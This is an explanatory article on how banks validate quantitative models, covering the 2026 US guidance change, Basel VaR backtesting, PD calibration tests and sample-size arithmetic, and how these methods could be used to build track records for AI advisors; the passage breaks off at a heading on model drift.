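# What bank model validation offers for tracking AI advisors against outcomes

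## What bank regulators mean by a model and its validation

Model validation is how a bank checks whether its quantitative models perform as expected and where they stop being reliable. Banks use these models to price loans, spot fraud, value securities and decide how much capital to hold against losses. Much of validation consists of comparing a model's predictions with what then happened. US bank supervisors have published guidance on validation since at least 2000, and they rewrote it in April 2026. AI systems now produce forecasts and recommendations too, and bank practice is an obvious place to look for a way to build track records for them.

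### One loan, then five

Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan and estimates a 2% chance that the borrower will default. Bankers call this figure the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to pay within a set period, usually one year. Most banks count a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days late. The set period is called the forecast horizon, and when it ends, the lender can check whether the borrower defaulted.

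The 2% came from a model. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US bank agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Here the inputs might be the borrower's income, debts and payment history. The theory is a statistical relation between those inputs and default, which the bank's analysts estimated from past loans. A spreadsheet that adds up the borrower's debts isn't a model under this definition, and neither is a fixed rule such as refusing anyone under 18.

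A year later, the lender knows whether the borrower repaid the loan, but that one result is weak evidence of whether the model's 2% estimate of default was right. If it was right, the lender should expect repayment 98 times in 100, but repayment would also be likely if the true chance of default was 6%. A default could mean that the model was wrong, or that this borrower was one of the expected 2 in 100.

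The lender needs many loans to judge the model's calibration and discrimination, and a model can be good at one but not the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 2%, about 20 should default, and if 60 do, the model has a calibration problem. Discrimination, which here is a statistical term unrelated to unfair treatment, is the model's ability to rank cases, giving higher risk to those that turn out badly.

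The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rolls both into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the stated probability for borrower i and oᵢ the outcome. Lower is better. Take five loans, of which only the last goes bad:

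| Loan | Stated PD | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 (repaid) | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.02 | 0 (repaid) | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 (repaid) | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 (repaid) | 0.0100 |
| E | 0.30 | 1 (defaulted) | 0.4900 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.5033, so the Brier score is 0.5033 / 5, or about 0.101. Nearly all of it comes from loan E, even though the lender had marked E as the riskiest of the five.

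Two other lenders assess the same borrowers. The first halves every PD, which leaves the ranking and therefore the discrimination unchanged, but its score worsens to 0.145. The second gives every borrower a PD of 20%. Its calibration on this sample is perfect because one borrower in five defaulted, but it can't tell the borrowers apart at all, and its score is 0.160.

Five loans are far too few to establish calibration, though. The first lender's PDs add up to 0.49 expected defaults, and one default occurred. Even if every PD were exactly right and defaults were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one default among the five.

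A forecaster can't improve their Brier score, on average, by stating a probability other than their honest estimate. If the true chance of default is q and the lender states p, the expected score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The lender can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

That second term also means that Brier scores are worth comparing only between forecasters who faced the same cases. In a portfolio where 2% of borrowers default, a lender who gives every borrower a 0% chance of default scores 0.0200, and one who gives every borrower a 2% chance scores 0.0196. Both scores look much better than the 0.101 above, but neither lender has identified any risky borrowers.

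### What each part of validation can show

Since 2011, US supervisors have divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. The parts are worth considering separately because they fail in different places.

To check conceptual soundness, a validator examines how the developers built the model, including its design, assumptions, data and the tests they ran. This check is especially useful because it can happen before the bank uses the model to make any loans. Suppose the analysts who produced the 2% figure used only loans from years of low unemployment. Someone reading the documentation would notice that quickly, whereas repayment figures would look good until the next recession. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that sent the older US guidance to banks in the western states, stresses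 validation in calm periods, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

Some models are hard to examine this way because nobody can follow the path from input to estimate. For those models, the agencies now suggest that it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or benchmarking, which compares the model's estimate with an alternative, such as another model's estimate.

Ongoing monitoring covers the model in use. Staff watch for changes in products, customers or market conditions that could take the model outside the range its developers intended. If a lender that used to serve salaried employees starts lending to self-employed drivers, the mix of applicants shifts in the first month, long before the first of those loans falls due. Monitoring also catches faults outside the formula, such as a coding error at installation or a branch applying a car-loan model to mortgages.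 Monitoring alone can't establish that the model's default probabilities are right, because the default rate can change without any visible change in the customers, and vice versa.

Outcomes analysis is any comparison of a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. It is the only part of validation that can show that the 2% estimate should have been 4%, because a model with respectable theory and steady inputs can still give the wrong number. Backtesting is a stricter form that compares forecasts with outcomes over a period the developers did not use to build the model, at the horizon the model forecasts. For a one-year PD, the lender must wait a year for the first complete comparison.

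Outcomes analysis can be used even when a validator can't inspect how a model works, which matters a good deal for AI. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies note that where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgement. They also recommend it for models bought from vendors, who may not share their code and data. Both situations apply to an AI system whose reasoning nobody can fully trace, rented from a company that does not disclose how it trained the system. The conceptual soundness of such a system is hard to assess, so validation has to rely more on outcomes.

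### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For fifteen years the main US text was SR 11-7, a Supervision and Regulation letter of 4 April 2011. The Federal Reserve wrote it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a booklet for examiners and 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which are similar to the PD model above.

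The new letter keeps much of the old structure, including the three parts of validation, the inventory of models, the documentation, the attention to vendors' products and the principle of effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes the old letter as comparatively prescriptive and the new one as tailored to risk. Under the new letter, a bank judges how much a model matters from its purpose and the size of the business that depends on it, and scales the checking to match.

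The definition of a model has narrowed since 2011. The 2011 definition included approaches whose inputs were partly or wholly qualitative or based on expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. The 2026 definition drops this clause and adds the word "complex". CRA thinks the new wording may exclude some common machine-learning techniques, such as the clustering methods banks use to segment customers.

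The timetable for validation has loosened too. The 2011 letter called for a periodic review of each model "at least annually". SR 26-2 sets no minimum interval, and the timing and frequency of validation vary with the model's purpose and method, the data available and other practical constraints. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

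SR 26-2 covers backtesting in less detail than the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's 2011 letter. The letter spelled out the two conditions given above, a sample period not used in development and a frequency that matches the forecast horizon. SR 26-2 mentions backtesting, alongside outlier analysis, as an example of outcomes analysis but does not define it. The 2011 letter also stated that adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" when results fall consistently outside the bank's preset thresholds, and SR 26-2 changed the wording to "may be warranted".

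Losing the backtesting definition is probably more serious than losing the annual review. A bank with one-year PDs gets new outcomes every year and has its own reasons to look at them. But the definition's two conditions, testing on unseen data and matching the test to the forecast horizon, are easy to skip without anyone noticing. A comparison that skips them can make a model look much better than it is. SR 26-2 still mentions out-of-sample and out-of-time tests in its passage on model development, but it has no equivalent of the horizon condition.

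SR 26-2 also has a narrower audience than SR 11-7, which applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

The agencies write that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So a large bank that never backtested its PD model would not draw criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but supervisors could step in if the neglect amounted to an unsafe practice or broke some other rule.

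### The footnote on AI, and what followed it

Another footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, on the ground that both are new and changing fast. Generative systems produce text or other content from patterns in their training data, and agentic systems plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The guidance still covers other AI. Coverage therefore depends on the technology, not the output. If a conventional machine-learning model and a language model read the same loan file and both return 2%, only the first is a model under SR 26-2.

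CRA points out that the boundary is less clear in practice because agentic systems often contain traditional models. The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out. CRA infers from this that supervisors still expect similar governance for generative AI, which is somewhat stronger than the wording supports.

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July CRA still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

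In June Reuters reported that supervisors had already begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for examiners to evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, from credit decisions and payments to fraud detection and customer service. "Super intelligence" is the current federal term and comes from an executive order. A footnote explains that it refers to the technologies formerly called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential, so the framework also covers AI that is no more capable than a person. Another footnote states that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the principles of SR 26-2 already apply to other systems.

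The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC's main idea is that a bank could tighten its controls as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This criterion differs from the one in the SR 26-2 footnote and is arguably better for AI that gives advice, because most of the danger there lies in what people do with the answer.

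Performance monitoring belongs to the oversight group. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that a bank may set its metrics, thresholds and reporting according to a system's potential consequences, its autonomy, how much its behaviour should vary and how fast it changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do material harm. Including rare events is sensible because an average such as the Brier score can hide one disastrous case among thousands of ordinary ones.

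Testing belongs to the assurance group, which covers evidence that controls keep working. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of the tests may depend on how material the use is. Morrison Foerster also reports that some model risk management principles may be instructive for AI, with adjustments for systems that can answer the same question differently on different days or that a vendor updates continuously.

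Under this general description of monitoring, a bank might measure how often staff accept a lending assistant's suggestions, how often its answers agree with policy, or how many of the loans it favoured went bad, though only the last of these is outcomes analysis.

The framework binds examiners only loosely. The OCC states that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. So neither SR 26-2 nor the framework requires a US bank to compare a generative system's forecasts with what happened.

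### The UK, the euro area and Canada

Supervisors elsewhere started from SR 11-7, but their rules have since diverged. The euro area has the strictest requirement to check models against outcomes, but it covers the narrowest range of models. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models covers only those that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, and CRA notes that the guide's expectations carry the force of binding regulation. The underlying law, the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, requires banks to regularly compare realised default rates with estimated probabilities of default for each grade of borrower, and to analyse the reasons when a realised rate falls outside the expected range.

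In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, covers models much more widely. One of its five principles is independent validation, which includes performance monitoring. Guideline E-23, from Canada's supervisor, OSFI, covers a model's whole life and has the broadest definition, which includes nearly any algorithm that turns data into an output, even opaque AI. The language model that returned a PD of 2% would count as a model in Canada, though it doesn't under SR 26-2. Neither the British nor the Canadian text is built around a single prescribed comparison like the European one for PDs, and it is hard to imagine one that would suit a category as wide as Canada's.

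### AI advisors and track records

An AI advisor is an AI system whose forecasts or recommendations people use to make decisions. The language model with the loan file is an AI advisor if a loan officer acts on its answer. So is a system that recommends a supplier to a company or forecasts the chance of a drought for a ministry. A track record is a complete, dated set of such a system's forecasts or recommendations, matched to what happened.

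The definition requires dates because they show that the forecast came before the outcome. Matching requires somebody to find out how things ended, which takes time and is easy to put off. People with something to sell have the most reason to neglect completeness. If the lender in the example above left loan E out of its record, its Brier score would improve from 0.101 to 0.003 with no change in the model.

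A lender's ordinary business meets these conditions with little extra effort. The lender makes the same kind of forecast thousands of times. Every loan has a start date and a schedule, which set the forecast horizon. The bank's payment system records whether the money arrived, and the contract and accounting rules largely settle what counts as a default. Losses are measured in dollars, so the bank can compare the cost of a missed default with the cost of turning away a good customer, and senior managers have a reason to care how accurate the forecasts are.

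Most advice is very different from this. An AI advisor might tell a firm to open an office in another country, for example. The firm makes such a decision perhaps once in a decade, there is no set date for judging the result, and its managers may disagree for years about whether the office was a success. The advice also affects the result, since a firm that doesn't open the office never learns how it would have done. The lender has a similar problem, because it sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted.

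## Backtesting: comparing forecasts with what happened

A lender that has kept its forecasts and waited for the outcomes can run a backtest. Counting the outcomes is usually easy, but interpreting the count takes some statistics, and the interpretation depends heavily on whether the outcomes were independent of one another.

### What counts as a backtest

A backtest requires outcomes from a period the developers did not use and a wait as long as the forecast horizon. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which accompanied SR 11-7 and lapsed with it in April, distinguishes backtesting from two easier checks that look similar.

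Say the lender's analysts build their PD model from 10,000 loans made between 2015 and 2019. The model's fit to those same loans, called in-sample fit, will nearly always look good, because the analysts chose its coefficients to match these borrowers, and extra variables improve the fit even when they are useless. A more careful team sets aside 2,000 loans at random, builds the model on the other 8,000 and tests it on the 2,000. This holdout test catches a model that fits only the quirks of its own data. But both groups of borrowers lived through the same years, with the same unemployment rate and lending policy, so the test can't show how the model will do when those change. In a backtest, the team would use the finished model to forecast defaults on loans made in 2020, then count the actual defaults a year later. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered the first two checks important in development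 but "not substitutes for back-testing".

A bank can also backtest on history by building the model on data up to 2019 and testing it on 2020 records it already holds. That meets the definition as long as nobody used the 2020 records to build the model, which can be hard to guarantee. An analyst who remembers 2020 may pick variables that happened to work that year, and a language model's training data may include reports of the outcomes.

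The agencies also wrote that the purpose "is to test the model, not individual forecast values". Loan E in the earlier example had a PD of 30% and defaulted, which is no evidence that 30% was wrong. A set of outcomes counts against a model when it falls outside the range that the model's forecasts imply. Staff then have to work out whether the model leaves out something important or has the wrong form (a straight line where the true relation bends, for instance), or whether the outcomes were just bad luck. Most of the statistics below help staff judge how plausible bad luck is as an explanation.

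### The Basel traffic light

Trading is the simplest case, because a bank can forecast its possible loss every evening and learn the result the next day. The forecast is called value at risk (VaR). At the 99% level, VaR is a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If tomorrow's VaR is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year.

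The standard test dates from the Basle (now spelled Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Committee brings together central banks and supervisors and sets standards that national regulators adopt. In the current version, the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank is in the green zone with up to four exceptions in 250 days, the amber zone (yellow in 1996) with five to nine, and the red zone with ten or more.

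If exceptions are independent and each day has the same chance q of one, the probability of exactly x exceptions is:

P(x) = C(250, x) × qˣ × (1 − q)²⁵⁰⁻ˣ

C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates these probabilities for a correct model and for several wrong ones. Sorted by zone, they come out as follows:

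| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test can flag a correct model or pass a faulty one. In any given year, a correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions, which would take it out of the green zone. A model with a 2% exception rate, twice what it should be, still has a 44% chance of staying green. Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If amber started at four exceptions, only 26% of the 2% models would stay green, but 24% of correct models would fail. This is why the Committee rejected a single pass mark and added a middle zone for inconclusive results.

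These differences matter more than they look. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a VaR that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% larger than one that covers 97%.

More data would make inaccurate models much easier to detect. With 1,000 days, the Committee's rule for setting the boundary would start the amber zone at 15 exceptions, and a model with a true exception rate of 2% would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the bank may have changed both its positions and its model. The Committee compromised by counting exceptions each quarter over the latest twelve months.

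The number of exceptions affects how much capital the bank must hold. The bank multiplies its own model's risk figure by a factor, which is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine, and reaches 2.00 in the red zone. Moving from the green zone to the red zone therefore raises the requirement by a third. The 1996 factors, which ran from 3 to 4, gave the same proportional increase.

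The first increase in the multiplier, from 1.50 to 1.70, has a statistical basis. A model with five exceptions in 250 days appears to cover 98% of days rather than the intended 99%. Under a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, and 1.50 × 1.13 is about 1.70. The increase therefore roughly corrects the model's underestimate if losses are normal. They often aren't, and the Committee set the increases partly with more extreme losses in mind. A lower VaR also means less capital, so a bank has some reason to report a low figure, and the penalty reduces that incentive.

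Some lesser-known backtesting rules are useful for anyone designing a track record. VaR describes the risk of the positions held at the end of the day, but actual profits also reflect trades made during the next day. Banks therefore count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if nobody had traded, and use the higher count in the test. If the forecast or the result for a day is missing, the day counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data.

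The Committee also had to choose which forecast to test. In 1996 the capital rules used a ten-day VaR, but a bank's positions change so much in ten days that comparing that forecast with actual results would mean little. The backtest uses a one-day VaR instead. This follows the rule that test and forecast should share a horizon, but it means the forecast being tested is not the one that set the capital.

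### Counting exceptions, and checking whether they cluster

The traffic light uses only the number of exceptions. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, put the same comparison into a formal test of frequency. Let x be the number of exceptions and f the observed share, x/250. The test statistic compares how likely the data are if the true rate is f with how likely they are if it is 1%:

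LR = 2 × [x ln(f / 0.01) + (250 − x) ln((1 − f) / 0.99)]

With enough data, a correct model gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Six exceptions give 3.56 and pass, while seven give 5.50 and fail. Unlike the traffic light, this test can also fail a VaR for having too few exceptions, which means it is too cautious. But 250 days isn't really enough data for the 3.84 cut-off to be accurate. A year with no exceptions gives 5.03 and fails, even though a correct model has an 8% chance of such a year.

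Neither test uses the order of the exceptions. Five exceptions scattered over a year are much less alarming than five in one week. Exceptions cluster when a model adjusts too slowly to changes in the market. Its VaR is then too high in calm months and too low in turbulent ones, but the yearly count of exceptions can still match the expected number.

In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) responded to a literature that mostly checked the total number of exceptions. His independence test compares the chance of an exception the day after another exception with the chance the day after an ordinary day. The tester adds the resulting statistic to Kupiec's and compares the sum with the 5% cut-off of 5.99.

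Kupiec's statistic for five exceptions in 250 days is 1.96, regardless of when they occur. If no two are on consecutive days, the independence statistic is about 0.2, and the model passes comfortably with a combined statistic of 2.2. If all five are on consecutive days, the independence statistic is about 31 and the model fails badly. The independence test would miss a pattern of exceptions on alternate days, because it only compares each day with the day before. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003) built a test on the number of days between exceptions, partly because existing tests had little power in samples of realistic size.

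Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, found that Kupiec's test and the joint test often fail to reject wrong VaR models. He ran 1,000 simulations of returns whose volatility rose and fell over time, then applied both tests to models he knew to be wrong. Kupiec's test rejected historical simulation, which estimates VaR from the past 500 returns, in 23% of the simulations, and the joint test rejected it in 33%. For a model that assumed constant volatility at the right average level, the rates were 21% and 25%. The tests almost never rejected some of the other wrong models, but those models' volatility estimates were close to the truth, so passing them may do little harm.

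Lopez proposed a score to go with the tests. Each exception adds one point plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeded VaR. In most of his comparisons, this score separated right models from wrong ones more often than a simple count of exceptions did. Such a score would be a sensible addition for advice too, since one very large error can matter more than several small ones.

### A year of loans

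A PD backtest has the same structure, with defaults in place of exceptions. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 one-year loans, each with a PD of 2%. It expects 20 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, and the chance of d or more defaults is:

P(D ≥ d) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = d to 1,000

This comes to 5.1% for 28 defaults and 3.3% for 29, so 28 is borderline at the usual 5% level. A lender that saw 35 defaults would conclude from this test that its PDs were too low.

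That conclusion may well be wrong, because defaults are not independent. A recession or a factory closure hits many borrowers at once. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, adapted the test using the one-factor Vasicek model, which also underlies the Basel II capital rules. In this model borrower i defaults if:

√ρ × X + √(1 − ρ) × ξᵢ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

X stands for the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and ξᵢ for the borrower's own luck. Both are standard normal variables. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, p is the PD, and ρ, the asset correlation, sets how much the economy matters. If ρ is zero, defaults are independent. For a large portfolio, the default rate that a correct model should exceed in only 5% of years is:

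Φ( (√ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.95) + Φ⁻¹(p)) / √(1 − ρ) )

With p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.12, the numerator is 0.570 − 2.054 = −1.484. Dividing by 0.938 gives −1.582, and Φ(−1.582) is 0.057. The threshold is therefore about 57 defaults, twice the threshold for independent defaults. Tasche's correction for a portfolio of finite size adds about one more.

This tolerance makes the test less able to detect an understated PD. Suppose the true PD is 4%, double the stated figure. If defaults were independent, a threshold of 28 would expose the error in about 98% of years. With an asset correlation of 0.12 and a threshold of 57, a single year would expose it only about 22% of the time. Most years also have fewer defaults than the average, because a few very bad years pull the average up. The median year for a correctly rated 2% portfolio has only about 14 defaults. A model that looks slightly too cautious for several years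 running may therefore be exactly right, or even too optimistic.

The weak point of this method is the choice of the correlation ρ, because a bank that could pick ρ after seeing the defaults could excuse almost any result. For 1,000 loans with a PD of 1%, the critical value is 15 defaults if defaults are independent, 24 if ρ is 0.05 and 39 if it is 0.2. Tasche thought 0.05 appropriate for Germany and advised against anything above 0.24, the highest value in the Basel II rules.

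The test in the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) keeps the assumption of independence. This is the Jeffreys test, which starts from a neutral prior belief about the default rate and updates it with the year's data. For N customers and D defaults, the updated belief is a beta distribution, and the p-value is the probability that this distribution puts on default rates at or below the stated PD:

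p-value = F(PD; D + ½, N − D + ½)

F is the cumulative beta distribution. With 1,000 loans and a PD of 2%, the p-value is about 4% for 28 defaults and about 6% for 27, so the Jeffreys test has almost the same cutoff as the binomial test. The formula still works if nobody defaulted. A low p-value is best read as a reason to investigate, since a mild recession could easily produce one for a correct model.

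The Jeffreys test checks only for PDs that are too low, because supervisors worry about banks holding too little capital. An AI advisor that exaggerates risks can also do harm by talking a lender out of good loans, so its users would want to test for errors in both directions.

Banks supervised by the ECB run the test once for the whole portfolio and once for each rating grade. If ten grades are each tested at the 5% level and the results are independent, a perfect model has a 40% chance of failing in at least one grade. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) applies methods that adjust for the number of tests. The crudest method divides the 5% by the number of grades, which further reduces the test's power.

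Banks also have to report how many customers they left out of the sample. For some groups, including customers with outdated ratings, they must report how many of those left out later defaulted. This is a good rule for any track record, because readers can then see whether the missing cases were worse than the rest.

### Ranking

All the tests so far concern calibration. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of defaulters a lender rejects against the share of good borrowers it rejects, as it tightens its cut-off. The AUC equals the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher PD than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless one.

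In the earlier example of five loans, the lender's AUC was 1 because loan E had the highest PD and was the only default. Halving every PD left the AUC at 1, while giving every loan a PD of 20% reduced it to 0.5. A lender can therefore have a high AUC even if its probabilities are very bad.

The ECB compares the current AUC with the one measured when the bank first validated the model:

S = (AUC at development − AUC now) / s

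Here s is the standard error of the current AUC, and an S above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. With 20 defaults among 1,000 loans, s is about 0.06. A fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.75 would give an S of about 0.8, which is not significant, though a lender would probably care about a loss of that size. The ECB lets banks with few defaults pool three years of data, which helps somewhat.

One advantage of the AUC over calibration tests is that it can be less affected by changes in the economy. If a recession roughly doubles every borrower's chance of default, the model's default forecasts become much too low, but its ranking of borrowers may still be accurate. A bank that uses both measures can tell whether a model's errors came from the change in the economy or from poor assessment of individual borrowers.

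### How many forecasts an AI advisor needs

Now suppose a vendor claims that its AI advisor is right 70% of the time on a defined set of yes-or-no questions, and a customer suspects that the true figure is 60%. The customer wants a test that wrongly rejects a true 70% claim only 5% of the time, and that catches a true 60% with 80% probability. The number of independent resolved forecasts it needs is:

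n = [ (1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6) ]²

The first number in the formula, 1.645, comes from the 5% error rate, and the second, 0.842, comes from the 80% power. The formula gives about 136 forecasts, and the customer would reject the claim if 86 or fewer of them turned out right.

The required number of forecasts grows quickly as the gap shrinks. Telling 70% from 50% takes about 35 forecasts, but telling 70% from 65% takes about 534. Many of the differences that vendors advertise are probably as small as the second. An advisor that makes one important forecast a week would take more than ten years to make 534.

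A hit rate also wastes information if the advisor states probabilities. A forecast of 95% and one of 55% both count as hits when the event happens. The customer can instead compare the number of events with the sum of the stated probabilities:

Z = Σ(oᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

As in the Brier score, pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ the outcome. Suppose the advisor gave 100 events a 70% chance and another 100 events a 90% chance. If its probabilities are right, the expected number of events that happen is 160, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. If only 150 happen, Z is −1.83, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this total, so it's worth repeating the test within bands of probability, as banks do with rating grades.

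### A thousand forecasts about one event

These sample sizes assume that the forecasts are independent. AI advisors could easily produce a thousand forecasts in a month, but if those forecasts share a cause, the record contains far less evidence than its length suggests.

An advisor might make 1,000 forecasts before a national election, about seats, ministers, tax rates and share prices. If nearly all of them depend on who wins, the advisor has in effect made one forecast, and its record will look very good or very bad depending on that result. Forecasts of house prices, bankruptcies and bank profits during one interest rate cycle have a similar but milder problem.

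Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation r, then n forecasts carry about as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 1,000 forecasts and a correlation of just 0.05, the effective number of independent forecasts (n_eff) is about 20. Adding more forecasts of the same kind barely helps, because n_eff can't exceed 1/r, which is also 20 here. The customer who needed 136 independent forecasts could not reach that number by collecting more of these.

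The loans show the same effect. At a PD of 2%, an asset correlation of 0.12 produces a correlation of only about 0.018 between two borrowers' actual defaults, but that is enough to make 1,000 loans equivalent to about 50 independent ones.

Spreading forecasts over unrelated events helps much more than making more forecasts. With 100 unrelated events, ten forecasts of each, and a correlation of 0.5 between forecasts of the same event, the formula's denominator uses ten in place of n. The 1,000 forecasts are then equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182, independent ones, which would be enough for the customer's test.

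If a thousand loan officers ask the same system about the same employer and get the same answer, the record contains only one forecast to compare with the outcome, so the repetition adds no evidence about the system's accuracy.

Nobody knows the true correlation between an advisor's forecasts, and even a long list of varied questions can share a cause that becomes obvious only later. A cautious reader might count the separate events behind a record and report that number alongside the total number of forecasts.

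In 1996 the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision noted that a major change in market conditions could cause many exceptions in a short time, all "occurring for the same reason", and that supervisors might then respond differently than they would to unrelated exceptions. It wanted them to make this allowance only in the most extraordinary circumstances, which seems wise, since almost any bank with a bad year could blame the market. An AI vendor could make the same excuse after a run of misses. The excuse would often be valid, but a run of successes should then be discounted in the same way. The fairest approach is to group forecasts by their likely common causes before anyone knows the outcomes.

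### Setting the threshold first, and what happens after a failure

The same reasoning applies to the pass mark. A tester who already has a year's results can choose among several tests, periods and significance levels, and one of them will usually give the answer somebody wants. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A customer who runs a test at the 5% significance level on fresh data every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the advisor is exactly as good as promised.

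Responses should also be decided in advance, because it's much easier to agree that a certain result would mean withdrawing a model than to withdraw it once a profitable business depends on it. The customer in the example could write down, before the first forecast, that it will test once, after 136 resolved forecasts, and that it will stop using the advisor in lending decisions if there are 86 or fewer hits. The 2011 guidance referred to "predetermined" thresholds. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, refers to "established" ones, which makes it less clear when a bank should set them.

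The consequences of failing a VaR backtest are largely fixed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires a bank to document and explain every exception, even in the green zone. In the amber zone, the supervisor imposes the higher capital factor. In the red zone, the supervisor must either raise the factor to its maximum or stop the bank from using the model to calculate capital. Separately, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model.

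The explanations matter because exceptions have different causes. In 1996 the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision separated errors in the system, such as an overseas office reporting its positions wrongly, from imprecise models, bad luck and losses on trades made during the day. Errors in the system were potentially the most serious. A bank with a result in the yellow zone normally had to hold more capital unless it could show that its model was sound. Putting the burden of proof on the bank is reasonable when the test is inconclusive, since the bank knows far more about its model than the supervisor does.

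For PD models, the response depends more on judgement. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require significant banks to report validation results for all their approved internal models of credit, market and counterparty risk. Under the ECB's 2019 instructions, the bank's own validators also grade each credit model on a four-step scale. A deficiency is major, for example, if it could change the bank's risk-weighted exposures, the base for its capital requirement, by 5% to 10%, and severe if it could change them by 10% or more.

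US guidance has no such schedule. The 2011 text called on banks to investigate why results had fallen outside the expected range and to have any recalibration independently reviewed, but the wording on repairs softened in 2026, as described earlier.

The older guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended a good way to test a repair, which was to run the original and adjusted models side by side and compare both with the same outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original.

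## Drift, and records that outlive the model version that earned them

A backtest covers a past period, and a model that passed one can later become less accurate. One possible cause is drift, a change over time in the model's inputs or in the link between inputs and outcomes. Another is that someone altered the model. Lenders try to work out which happened because the remedies differ.

### A changed mix, a changed link and an altered model

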